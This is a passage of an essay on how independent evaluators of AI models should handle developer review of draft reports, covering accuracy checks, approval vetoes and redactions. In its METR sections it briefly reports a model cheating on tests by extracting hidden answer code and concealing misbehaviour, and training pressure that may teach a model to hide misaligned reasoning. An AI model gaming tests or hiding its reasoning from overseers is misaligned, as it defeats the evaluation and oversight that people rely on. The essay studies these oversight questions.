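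The word "serious" is a harder case. Suppose the draft says that the chatbot has "a serious safety failure", and the developer wants "a limited weakness". The developer can't use an accuracy check to get a milder adjective just because it prefers one, but it can challenge the facts behind the evaluator's choice. If the evaluator called the failure serious because the chatbot gave complete instructions, and an expert shows that the instructions leave out an essential step, the evaluator has to reconsider. Similarly, CQC may change a draft rating if the evidence for it turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete.

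An evaluator can make a draft easier to check by defining "serious". If the report defines a serious failure as an answer that an untrained person could follow, the evaluator and the developer can discuss whether a particular answer fits that definition. Without one, they will argue about what the word means, and the outcome will probably depend on which side is more patient.

A missing mitigation is the most difficult case, because every sentence in the draft may be true. For example, the developer may reply that it also monitors accounts and suspends people who keep asking for dangerous help. If the draft doesn't mention this, readers will think the safeguard was the only protection. An accuracy check can properly cover such an omission, but the evaluator needs to know when the monitoring began.

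In a very similar example from CQC, an inspector asks for a safety policy, a senior staff member replies that there isn't one, and the draft report records this. If the provider then shows that the policy existed at the time, CQC includes that in the report and considers it in its judgement. If the provider wrote the policy after the inspection, CQC mentions it in the report but leaves it out of the judgement.

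The evaluator can apply the same test. If the monitoring started in September, the evaluator should mention it in the report and leave the August finding unchanged. If it was already running in August, the evaluator should include it in the assessment. Even then, the developer has shown only that the monitoring existed. The evaluator made 60 dangerous requests from one account in five days, and if nobody suspended that account, the report should include that too.

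### How often comments change a report

CQC's *Dash Review* (2024), a set of answers it prepared for a government review, counts 140 challenges from 684 published assessments, or about one in five. These challenges led CQC to change its score for a category of evidence in 29 cases. It changed the overall rating in seven, which is about 1% of the assessments and 5% of the challenges.

These low numbers could mean that the drafts were mostly right, that providers sent weak evidence or that CQC was reluctant to change its findings. The figures don't show which of these explanations are correct. They also leave out corrections that improved the text without changing a score, which are probably the most common kind.

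Older figures show that the number of challenges can vary widely. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, used freedom of information law to obtain data on 20 English hospital trusts. East Kent made 500 challenges to four draft reports, while London North West made two challenges. Imperial College Healthcare made 275, and none of its ratings changed. Buckinghamshire made 39, and CQC changed three of the trust's ratings.

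Counting comments is a poor way to judge either the draft or the check. CQC's chief inspector of hospitals told HSJ that some comments concerned grammar and style, and that trusts often repeated the same point across several reports. CQC also could not tell HSJ how many challenges it had upheld, because it had no accurate classification of what "upheld" meant. An evaluator can avoid this problem by deciding, before it sends the draft, how to record each outcome.

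In East Kent's case, CQC changed nine ratings, raising seven and lowering two from "requires improvement" to "inadequate". A challenge can evidently lead an inspector to conclude that a draft rating was too generous. If developers knew that an evaluator could revise a challenged finding in either direction, they might be more careful about which findings they challenged.

### What happened when AI companies saw their scores

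The Transparency Index reports unusually detailed figures on how AI companies respond to a draft. It scores companies out of 100, with one point for each question they disclose enough about, such as how much energy they used to train a model or whether they protect whistleblowers. The researchers have shown companies their draft scores in each edition, but have changed what companies can do about a low score.

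For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), researchers searched for public information about ten companies, scored it, and gave the companies two weeks to object. All ten responded, and eight contested specific scores. Those eight contested 70 scores in total (8.75 each on average) and gained a net ten points (1.25 each on average), so the researchers left most of the contested scores unchanged.

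For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit their own reports, and 14 developers did. The researchers scored the reports, then discussed the scores with the companies over several weeks by email and video call. A company could now respond to a low score by disclosing something new. New information raised the average score by 14.2 points, but this figure includes new information from the companies' first submissions, so it overstates the effect of their objections.

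The companies also approved the release of these transparency reports, which contained their disclosures, but the researchers kept control of the scores. When a company had disclosed something useful but not enough to earn a point, the published report made that clear.

In 2025, only seven companies agreed to submit reports. The researchers compiled reports for six others and sent draft scores to all 13, giving them one week for a first response. Wan and colleagues write that companies "clarified, corrected, or otherwise updated disclosures" for an average of 18.9 questions and gained an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. A few changes came from the researchers making their own standard more consistent.

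Those averages fit seven companies, not 13, since 68 points divided by seven is 9.71. They presumably describe the seven companies that had prepared their own reports. On that reading, the companies responded on 132 questions and gained a net 68 points, or about one point for every two questions. In 2023 the figure was one point for every seven questions.

In 2025 a company could earn a point by publishing the missing information, while in 2023 it mostly had to show that the researchers had overlooked or misread something. This is a likelier explanation for the change than less accurate draft scores, since the scorers agreed with each other more often in 2025 (89.4% of the time) than in 2023 (85.2%). The 2025 figures combine corrections with new disclosures, so they don't show how many draft scores were wrong.

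CQC would have put a new disclosure in the report but kept it out of the rating. The Index's approach is reasonable for its purpose, because a company that publishes its energy use when asked has become more transparent. But a safety evaluator should follow CQC, because the old safeguard failed 18 times even if the developer repairs it after reading the draft.

The Index also shows how uneven engagement by companies can affect a comparison. AI21 Labs finished with 66 points, so its draft score must have been 47, close to the scores of companies in the middle of the final table. The 68 points the seven companies gained raised the average for all 13 by about five. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and that scores partly depend on a company's effort.

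The effort a developer puts into checking drafts may be part of what researchers want to capture in a measure of openness, but it would distort a measure of safety. A developer that assigns 20 engineers to read every draft could look safer than one that never replies, even if their chatbots are equally dangerous. Neither company has any reason to tell the evaluator about an error that raised its score.

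### How true corrections can bias a result

Suppose the developer's engineers read the draft on the safeguard and look up the records of the 18 failures. They notice that six came from one batch of ten trials, in which the evaluator's script resent each refused request up to five times. According to the draft, every trial allowed one attempt. These ten trials were therefore harder for the safeguard than reported, so the developer sends the evaluator the records and asks it to remove the ten trials.

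The developer is right. Without that batch, 12 failures remain in 50 trials, and the failure rate drops from 30% to 24%.

But ten other trials had the opposite fault and were easier than the report claims. The script had run them through a school account, which has an extra filter, and the chatbot refused every request. If the evaluator removes these trials too, it has 12 failures in 40 trials, which is 30% again.

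The draft's figure was right only because two errors happened to cancel out. The developer's correction was true and well supported, but applying it alone would have made the published figure less accurate.

The developer didn't need to hide anything for this to happen. Its engineers wanted to know why the failure rate was so high, so they looked at the failures. The school-account trials had no failures, so the engineers had no reason to look at them. If someone at the company had noticed the school account and kept quiet, the evaluator would have received the same comments.

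A little algebra shows when one-sided correction does damage. Let *H* be the number of percentage points by which errors against the company raise the failure rate, and *L* the number by which errors in its favour lower it. The draft is then wrong by *H* − *L*. If the company reports every error against it and none in its favour, the corrected figure is too low by *L*. (These effects don't add up quite so neatly when a correction removes trials, but they come close.)

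In the example, *H* and *L* are both six points, so one-sided correction turns a draft with no net error into a report that is six points too low. In general, one-sided correction brings the figure closer to the truth only when *H* is more than twice *L*. It always helps if the evaluator made no errors in the company's favour, but it makes the figure less accurate if the errors in each direction were of similar size.

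It is uncertain which of these is more common in AI testing. For tests of dangerous abilities, *L* may often be larger, because a model that the tester has set up badly will tend to perform worse and so look safer, and the developer has little incentive to point out the mistake.

In a single report, the six-point difference hardly matters with so few trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37% for 12 failures in 50, and from about 18% to 45% for 12 in 40, so the two ranges overlap heavily. But one-sided corrections don't cancel out over many reports the way chance errors tend to. A regulator that read a hundred such reports would come away with too favourable a picture of the industry, however many trials each evaluator had run.

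### Keeping the corrections balanced

The evaluator needs to find the errors that the developer didn't mention. Refusing the developer's corrections would not solve this problem, since the evaluator would then knowingly publish ten bad trials.

The evaluator can begin by attaching evidence to each factual claim in the draft. The sentence about 18 failures would cite numbered transcripts, and the description of the method would cite the settings that the script recorded for each trial. This lets the developer check a claim without asking for all the records, and it makes the evaluator check its own work first. An evaluator that had listed the settings for all 60 trials would probably have found both bad batches before anyone else saw the draft.

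The evaluator should also ask the developer for evidence about all the trials. "Please confirm the model version, account type and filters for these 60 sessions" is a better request than "Please tell us about any errors". The developer could still withhold something, but only by answering a direct question incompletely.

When the evaluator accepts a correction, it should search the whole dataset for other errors of the same type, including errors that helped the company. For example, if ten trials had the wrong number of attempts, it would check the settings of the other 50. Ideally, the person checking would decide which trials to exclude before learning which had failed. Checking thousands of trials may take too long, in which case the evaluator can check a random sample that includes both failures and refusals.

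If the same model is still available, repeating the 20 bad trials with the right settings is better than deleting them. The evaluator gets its sample of 60 back, and neither side can accuse the other of choosing which trials to drop.

Readers should be able to see what changed between the draft and the final version. GAO's optional mention of technical comments isn't enough for this. A public change log for the invented report might contain three entries:

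| Proposed change | Raised by | Evidence | Decision | Failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove ten trials that allowed repeated attempts | Developer | Developer's server records | Accepted | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Remove ten trials run through a school account | Evaluator | Settings recorded by its script | Accepted | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Stop counting freely available information as a failure | Developer | None; the dispute is about method | Rejected | 12 of 40 (30%) |

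A reader can learn from this log that the company's factual correction was sound, that the evaluator also looked for errors in the other direction, and that the two sides still disagree about what counts as a failure. A log with only the first entry would be suspicious. The rejected request also belongs in the log, because without it outsiders couldn't tell whether the evaluator accepts everything a company asks for.

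AI evaluators have reported little of this kind of context. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they described various aspects of the work. The average was 1.10 for review and communication, which includes independent review and ways to submit corrections. It was only 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, so a report could earn full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

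The developer's comments should also appear with the report. GAO's *Report Content* says that an audit report should include a summary of the officials' views. Printing the comments in the developer's own words also lets readers see what the developer did not dispute. If it writes four pages about the definition of failure but never disputes the number of failures, readers can reasonably assume that it accepts the number. A very long response can go in an appendix, and a summary checked by the developer can appear beside the finding.

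The evaluator should treat changes to wording as carefully as changes to figures. A developer who fails to get a figure changed may still persuade a tired author to replace "serious" with "notable" in the final draft. FINRA requires written approval when an analyst changes a rating. Similarly, before softening a conclusion, the author should write down which new fact justifies the change, get a colleague outside the project to agree, and log the old and new wording.

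## Approval of a report by the company it examines

An author who checks a draft with a company can still publish despite its objections, unless a contract gives the company an approval right, which is the power to refuse publication.

An accuracy check and an approval right look the same until the developer and the evaluator disagree. The invented developer might object to the word "serious", and the evaluator might consider its arguments and decide to keep the word. After an accuracy check, the evaluator publishes the report with "serious" in it and the developer's objection beside it. Under an approval right, the evaluator can't publish until the developer consents. The developer can therefore block the report without a good argument, or by not answering the evaluator's emails.

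### The terms that OpenAI published

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. Under one excerpt, the tester may use its own results for research and academic publication on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and the tester must submit the work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

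Besides trade secrets, the condition about confidential information covers OpenAI's non-public models, everything those models produce, and any work the tester created or discovered by using them. If the invented chatbot were still unreleased, the figure of 18 failures in 60 trials would be the developer's confidential information, even though the evaluator designed the test, ran it and counted the failures.

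Under these terms, a model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. Any public warning before launch therefore concerns a non-public model, so the tester needs OpenAI's consent to publish a report while it could still affect whether customers get the model.

The definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of models. Testers sometimes receive a version that answers harmful requests, so they can measure what the model can do without its safeguards. The public doesn't get that version, so on a plain reading the results of testing it stay confidential even after launch.

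Another excerpt, probably from a different type of agreement, uses "Researcher" instead of "Supplier" for the tester and has looser terms. The researcher may include results from the publicly available version in a noncommercial publication without OpenAI's approval. Most other information, except trade secrets, stops being confidential after two years. That is a long time in this field, and a warning about a model that old would have little practical use.

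None of the excerpts lists the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval or sets a deadline for its answer, though the full contracts may. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester whose report OpenAI blocked might not be free to say that it had needed permission.

OpenAI gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons for approving publications. It says that non-disclosure agreements let it share non-public information with testers, and that it tries to allow publication that advances the understanding of safety without exposing that information. These are ordinary concerns. Someone who has read a model's raw reasoning or used it without safeguards could accidentally leak more than someone with a paid account.

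But a confidentiality review and an accuracy check would deal with both concerns. The approval right also lets the company refuse a report for any other reason, such as embarrassment. OpenAI doesn't defend that power, and it told Reuters in October 2026 that it did not want the right to approve full texts.

### What OpenAI's review changed in METR's reports

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, with a "note on independence" and some redactions. On the online forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that, as the note explained, none of the redactions had affected the report's conclusions or tone. He said METR had removed details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He thought the review was reasonable for a public report that was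 not meant as formal oversight.

The most interesting item is the checklist, a set of questions to OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Readers of the public report therefore had to take part of the evidence on trust. But nothing on Sato's list suggests that OpenAI removed a bad result.

METR's next published review concerned gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. Before releasing it, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst a malicious user could do. METR reviewed the method behind these experiments and made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, but METR's table lists only eight as adopted.

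METR published its account in October 2025, again after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it, and disclosed one material edit. METR had urged OpenAI to set out clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" dangerous capabilities. METR's discussion of OpenAI's response originally mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's research paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential.

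METR says it did not change its conclusions or takeaways after the review, and the published text gives some support for this. METR still reports that OpenAI had not published the criteria, and that OpenAI claimed to have internal thresholds but would not share them. Of METR's six urgent recommendations, the one about these criteria was the only one it counted as just partially addressed. So the single edit removed evidence about the point METR was least satisfied with. Readers cannot tell whether the difference between the drafts was trivial.

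METR disclosed in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the review was a check for confidential information, not an approval of conclusions about risk, and METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. It is a little odd that communications staff had to approve the text if the review was only about confidentiality. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public.

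The same note says that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI still required approval of METR's report in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR also reported that the model had concealed misbehaviour. If OpenAI had used its approval right to suppress embarrassing findings, it would probably have suppressed these first. However, the report was not purely critical, because METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected such behaviour and told METR about it.

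This record is better than the contract terms would suggest. But it includes only reports that OpenAI approved, so it doesn't show how often a company refuses approval.

### How a veto can matter when nobody uses it

An evaluator that knows a company can block its report has a reason to cut a sentence before the company sees it. METR's statements that it did not change its tone cover what happened after OpenAI's review. They don't show whether the authors would have written the first draft differently for a company with no power over the report, and the authors may not know themselves.

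The best documentation of this kind of restraint is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. It also says its need for good working relationships affected its judgement, for example about which redactions to resist.

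This admission is mild, because a careful author would drop an indefensible and irrelevant claim anyway. More importantly, the four companies had no approval rights over that report, so the self-restraint METR documented came from depending on their goodwill. A veto would probably add to that pressure, but how much is a guess.

A company can also narrow the scope of a review. For the gpt-oss review, OpenAI's guidelines limited METR to recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned better testing, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had included mitigations. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR documented the narrow scope, but it would be a fairly weak inference that OpenAI chose it to avoid unwelcome answers, since an approaching release date would explain the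 14-day limit just as well.

Approval rights may influence which evaluators a company invites, though this is also an inference. A company that reviews drafts learns which evaluators resist its changes and which accept them, and it can favor the more compliant ones when it offers the next contract. An evaluator that is not invited back will rarely find out why.

The fear of losing access is better supported, though the clearest case comes from social media. In July 2021 Facebook, whose rules forbid automated data collection, removed the accounts of researchers who had used it to study political advertising. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* argues that a platform's power to withdraw research tools "likely has a dampening effect" on what researchers study and publish. The hedge is warranted because nobody can count the studies that other researchers then decided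 not to begin.

### How blocked reports mislead readers

Suppose evaluators finish one report on each of ten chatbots, and four of the reports are unfavourable. The developers approve all six favourable reports and block two of the four unfavourable ones. Readers then see eight reports, two of them unfavourable, and conclude that 25% of chatbots have serious problems, when the true figure is 40%.

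Every sentence in the eight published reports may be correct. The error comes from the two missing reports, so checking the published ones cannot reveal it.

If *u* is the true share of unfavourable reports and *b* is the fraction of those that companies block, the share that readers see is

*u*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ub*).

With *u* at 0.4 and *b* at 0.5, this gives 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 25%. If companies blocked every unfavourable report, readers would see only the six favourable ones. A reader who knew *b* could calculate the true share of unfavourable reports, but nobody outside the companies knows *b* for AI evaluations.

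A public list of evaluations would help even if it gave no results. If readers knew that ten had begun, they would notice that two were missing and could work out that between two and four of the ten were unfavourable. They would also ask the two developers what had happened. A company removes this check when it keeps an evaluation's existence secret until it approves the report.

The distortion can be worse when companies block nothing. If the evaluators expect a veto and tone down all four unfavourable reports until the developers will accept them, readers see ten reports and no serious problems, and each developer can truthfully say it has never blocked a report.

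### What happened in clinical trials

Drug companies have had similar powers over medical research for decades. A company that wants to test a drug usually pays doctors at hospitals and universities to recruit and treat the patients. The doctors want to publish the results, but their agreements with the company may limit what they can publish. Researchers can study these limits because many appear in the protocol, the plan that goes to an ethics committee before a trial starts.

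*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006), the Danish version of a paper in the medical journal JAMA, examined 44 protocols of industry-initiated trials from 1994–95. In 22 of them, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints, for a total of 40 of 44 (91%). None of the published trial reports mentioned these constraints. The researchers found similar constraints in another 44 protocols from 2004.

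According to the blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), the study's older sample included only trials that had led to a publication. This excluded any trial whose results the company had kept entirely out of the journals. The study therefore shows how often companies had the power to block publication, but not how often they used it.

A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), examined trial protocols that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 647 trials with industry involvement, 456 had protocols that mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of these (86%), the company had the right to disapprove or at least review publications. Only 39 agreements left the doctors unconstrained, and the other 24 protocols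 referred to separate documents that the researchers could not see.

The 86% figure covers both vetoes and review rights. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two separately, but they merged them because the protocols were too ambiguous. It would therefore be wrong to cite 86% as the share of trials in which a company could block publication.

The researchers also found a journal article for 61% of the trials with a constraining agreement and 72% of those without one. The selection effect could explain this 11-point gap, but so could chance, easily, because the second group has only 39 trials. The groups also differed in more than their agreements, since doctors rather than companies had sponsored most of the unconstrained trials. Kasenda and colleagues say that they cannot estimate how far the agreements changed, delayed or prevented publications.

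Their evidence on disclosure is stronger. They compared 268 published trials with the original protocols, and 197 of the articles (74%) did not mention the publication agreement. In another 25, the authors suggested they had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials included a constraint on publication. METR has done much better, telling readers in its notes who had to approve a report and what the company could have blocked. Another evaluator could include such a note with almost no extra work unless its contract forbids it.

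A more recent Danish study, *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, covers 42 trials from 2012 and 2013, using documents obtained through freedom of information requests. The company had explicitly constrained publication in 30 of them. In about a third of the 42 trials, the company could comment on a manuscript and the doctors had to comply with the comments. A contract might call this a right to comment, but it gives the company a right of approval over every sentence it chooses to comment on.

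### Independence without an approval right

A large study of the effects of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election shows how a company can influence research that it has no power to block. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on the study with outside academics. Under the terms described in the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, Meta could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, it could not restrict or censor findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the writing.

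The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism and mass communication. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and did 41 interviews. He concluded in "Independence by Permission", published in *Science*, that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for others. He explained why to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

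The outside academics never had the raw data on individual users. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen, but they depended on those researchers to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta did not provide it. After *Science* accepted the paper, an academic said it would have been nice to have such data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had been holding back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

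Meta also influenced the order in which the papers came out. Its researchers recommended finishing a group of experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. Many of the first headlines reported that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. But the academics agreed to the order, and Wagner acknowledges that experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal.

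The choice of researchers also mattered. The academics already had links to Social Science One, an earlier project for sharing Facebook data, and Wagner said one could argue that Meta had in effect vetted them in advance. But several were long-standing critics of social media platforms, and the group accepted no money from Meta.

*Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* points out that academics who study medicines, tobacco or food can often produce their own data, but only the platforms hold platform data. Evaluators of an unreleased AI model are in the same position as the academics who worked with Meta. Even a developer with no right to approve the report can decide which questions the evaluators can answer and who gets to ask them.

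Still, the academics' control over publication was worth having. Wagner said in 2023 that at least 13 more papers were coming, some of them less likely to make Meta look good. Those papers would have been at risk if Meta had been able to veto findings.

### Would developers refuse access without it?

The main argument for approval rights is that, in practice, a report the developer had to approve is better than no report. A developer won't show outsiders an unreleased model, its raw reasoning or records of internal incidents unless it can stop secrets from getting out. No contract can list every secret in advance, and nobody can take one back after publication. So the developer insists on approving the whole text, and an evaluator that refuses gets no access.

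METR accepts much of this. It says in its notes that it is "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive information, and that evaluations under these terms are an excellent step forward. If METR had refused to sign, the public might not know how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests.

But the Frontier Risk Report is evidence against the prediction that companies will give less access when they have less control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. None of them could veto the public report. They received a draft one week before the planned publication date, explicitly as notice and not for approval. METR says the project had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier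 outside evaluations.

The companies did keep some control, however. Each approved which of its own non-public information METR could disclose. Each could also leave the project at any time before giving that approval, and METR would not tell anyone. The right to leave silently is much like a veto, because a company that dislikes its results can keep them from being published. Readers of the report cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

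OpenAI was also inconsistent about making approval a condition of serious access. It took part in this project without a right to approve the report, then required that right for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation a few months later. Perhaps it worries less about a report that covers four companies, particularly since METR tried not to invite comparisons between them.

Since then, at least one evaluator has obtained deep access on narrower terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the embedded assessments OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 give evaluators access to resources such as source code and training data. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". A company can also protect itself by limiting what the evaluator agrees to publish. After METR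 and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Kasenda and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which about 85% of 107 American medical schools said they would not approve contracts that let a company revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish results. Drug companies still kept working with medical schools. The schools were describing their policies, and actual contracts may have been weaker, since another survey found that medical schools routinely took part in industry research that broke medical journals' guidelines on publication rights. But when about 90 schools have the same rule, a company can't easily find one that will accept its terms. AI evaluators are few and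 small, and if one refuses a developer's terms, the developer can go to another unless the evaluators have agreed to refuse the same terms.

The argument for approval is probably strongest when the evaluator is new and has never shown that it can keep a secret. Anthropic has reserved approval rights for such firms. But a new evaluator also depends the most on being invited back, so it is the most likely to soften a draft that the company can block. A company worried about an inexperienced evaluator could give it less sensitive material at first, instead of taking control of its conclusions.

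An evaluator that can get access only by accepting an approval clause may still decide to accept it. It should then ask for a contract that lists the permitted grounds for refusal and sets a date after which silence counts as consent. It should also ask for permission to announce the evaluation when it begins. METR had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would not use its review to approve conclusions about risk, and OpenAI would have lost nothing by signing that understanding if it meant to keep to it.

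## Removing confidential or dangerous information

A company that cannot veto a report may still have a good reason to keep part of it from the public. A confidentiality review lets the company request redactions, but it must identify each passage and explain why it should be removed. The rest of the report is published even if the company objects.

The scope of such a review depends on what the contract counts as confidential. For example, OpenAI would not let METR mention an old draft in its gpt-oss review, though the draft isn't obviously a trade secret and seems unlikely to endanger anyone.

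### What a company may reasonably ask to remove

The draft report on the invented chatbot might include the exact wording of the 60 requests, the chatbot's answers, a description of the filter, the names of two engineers and the address of an internal server. The developer could object to any of these, but not always for the same reason. The reason affects who can agree to publication and whether it would be safe to publish the information later.

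The filter's design is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because rivals don't have it. Only the company loses if it gets out, so the company can decide to release it. Anthropic, for example, removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains models and how one generation differs from the next. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that competitors would plausibly benefit from them. A vaguer description is often enough for readers. "The filter checks each answer after the chatbot has written it" explains what the filter does without helping anyone copy it.

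The engineers' names are personal data, as are any messages from real customers. The developer can't waive its engineers' privacy for them. The evaluator can usually replace a name with a role, such as "the manager who approved the release", although this won't hide the person's identity in a team of three. Using a role also stops the developer from citing privacy to remove criticism of the decision.

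The server's address is a security detail that would mainly help an intruder, and it stops mattering once the company changes it. In 2026, Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" as the label for one of its redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) suggested "public safety and operational security reasons" instead. "Public safety" alone implies that the company removed the passage only to protect other people, when it was also protecting its own systems.

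The requests and answers are dangerous information because they could help a reader cause harm. A responsible evaluator would remove them even if the developer had no objection. The evaluator can still publish the number of failures, the type of request and the definition of a failure, and share the exact wording privately with a government institute or another qualified tester.

The evaluator also has confidential information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs information that the other would rather keep private. If the draft lists all 60 test requests, the developer could train its next chatbot to refuse those 60 and leave it just as likely to answer similar ones. An evaluator that wants to reuse its test may therefore have to redact the draft before the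 developer sees it.

### When the secret is the evidence

Most requests to remove confidential information are easy to settle because readers don't need it. For example, they don't need a server's address to understand how often a safeguard failed. Requests are much harder to settle when the confidential information is needed to prove the finding.

Suppose the developer advertises that its chatbot refuses 99% of a set of 200 dangerous questions. In the evaluator's own test, the chatbot failed to refuse 18 of 60 questions, a refusal rate of only 70%. With access to internal records, the evaluator finds that 140 of the developer's 200 questions were in the chatbot's training data, along with example refusals, which probably explains the gap. The evaluator concludes that the advertised score is unreliable.

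The developer replies that the contents of its training data are a trade secret. The concern is reasonable, since a rival could learn a great deal from a full list of sources. But the evaluator can report that 140 of the 200 questions were in the data without saying where the data came from.

If the developer says even the number is confidential, the evaluator could write "a large share". If the developer rejects that too, the evaluator can only write "the advertised score is unreliable, for reasons we cannot give". Each change protects slightly more of the developer's information but gives the reader much less reason to believe the conclusion. With the last version, the developer can also deny the finding in public, and the evaluator can't produce its evidence without breaking the contract.

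When deciding whether a passage is confidential, it helps to ask what a rival would learn from that exact sentence. The claim "our training data is secret" is too broad to answer this, because it covers a whole subject. A rival that reads "140 of 200" learns almost nothing about how to build a chatbot, but a customer learns that the advertised score means very little.

METR and Anthropic reached a compromise of this type in October 2025. METR was reviewing Anthropic's report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had removed its explanation of how it ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two of its models, and METR asked it to summarise what it had removed. The public version then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the computation needed to reach the same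 performance with a fixed set of algorithms, but did not include the estimate itself. Readers could see what kind of evidence METR had relied on but could not judge its quality.

METR also asked whether Anthropic's training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because a model under that pressure might learn to keep misaligned goals out of what it writes. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR couldn't publish these answers, but it could say in its review that there had been training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning "to a limited extent". Readers needed little more than that to understand why METR thought Anthropic might be overconfident.

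### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For each one, Anthropic can redact both its own risk report and METR's review, which Anthropic checks before METR publishes it.

In October 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its report and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR assessed their scope, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them, whether they reasonably balanced the company's interests with the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified on balance, although those about effective compute and the differences between models mattered to its own assessment.

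METR was slightly more critical of Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model in March 2026, which had five redactions. Anthropic said that four of them protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them.

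Anthropic's checks led to few changes in METR's own text. METR reported no changes in October 2025. In March 2026, it reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how the new model's scale and training differed from its predecessor's. The published review still says that these differences may have been large enough to undermine Anthropic's argument that the two models would behave alike.

The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), covered the risk that AI might automate research. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold for concern. It then told METR privately that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question.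 METR published that fact and leading phrases from the questionnaire, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review.

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic wasn't using confidentiality to hide embarrassing information, at least in that case. Anthropic could still have vetoed the March and May reviews altogether. But it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

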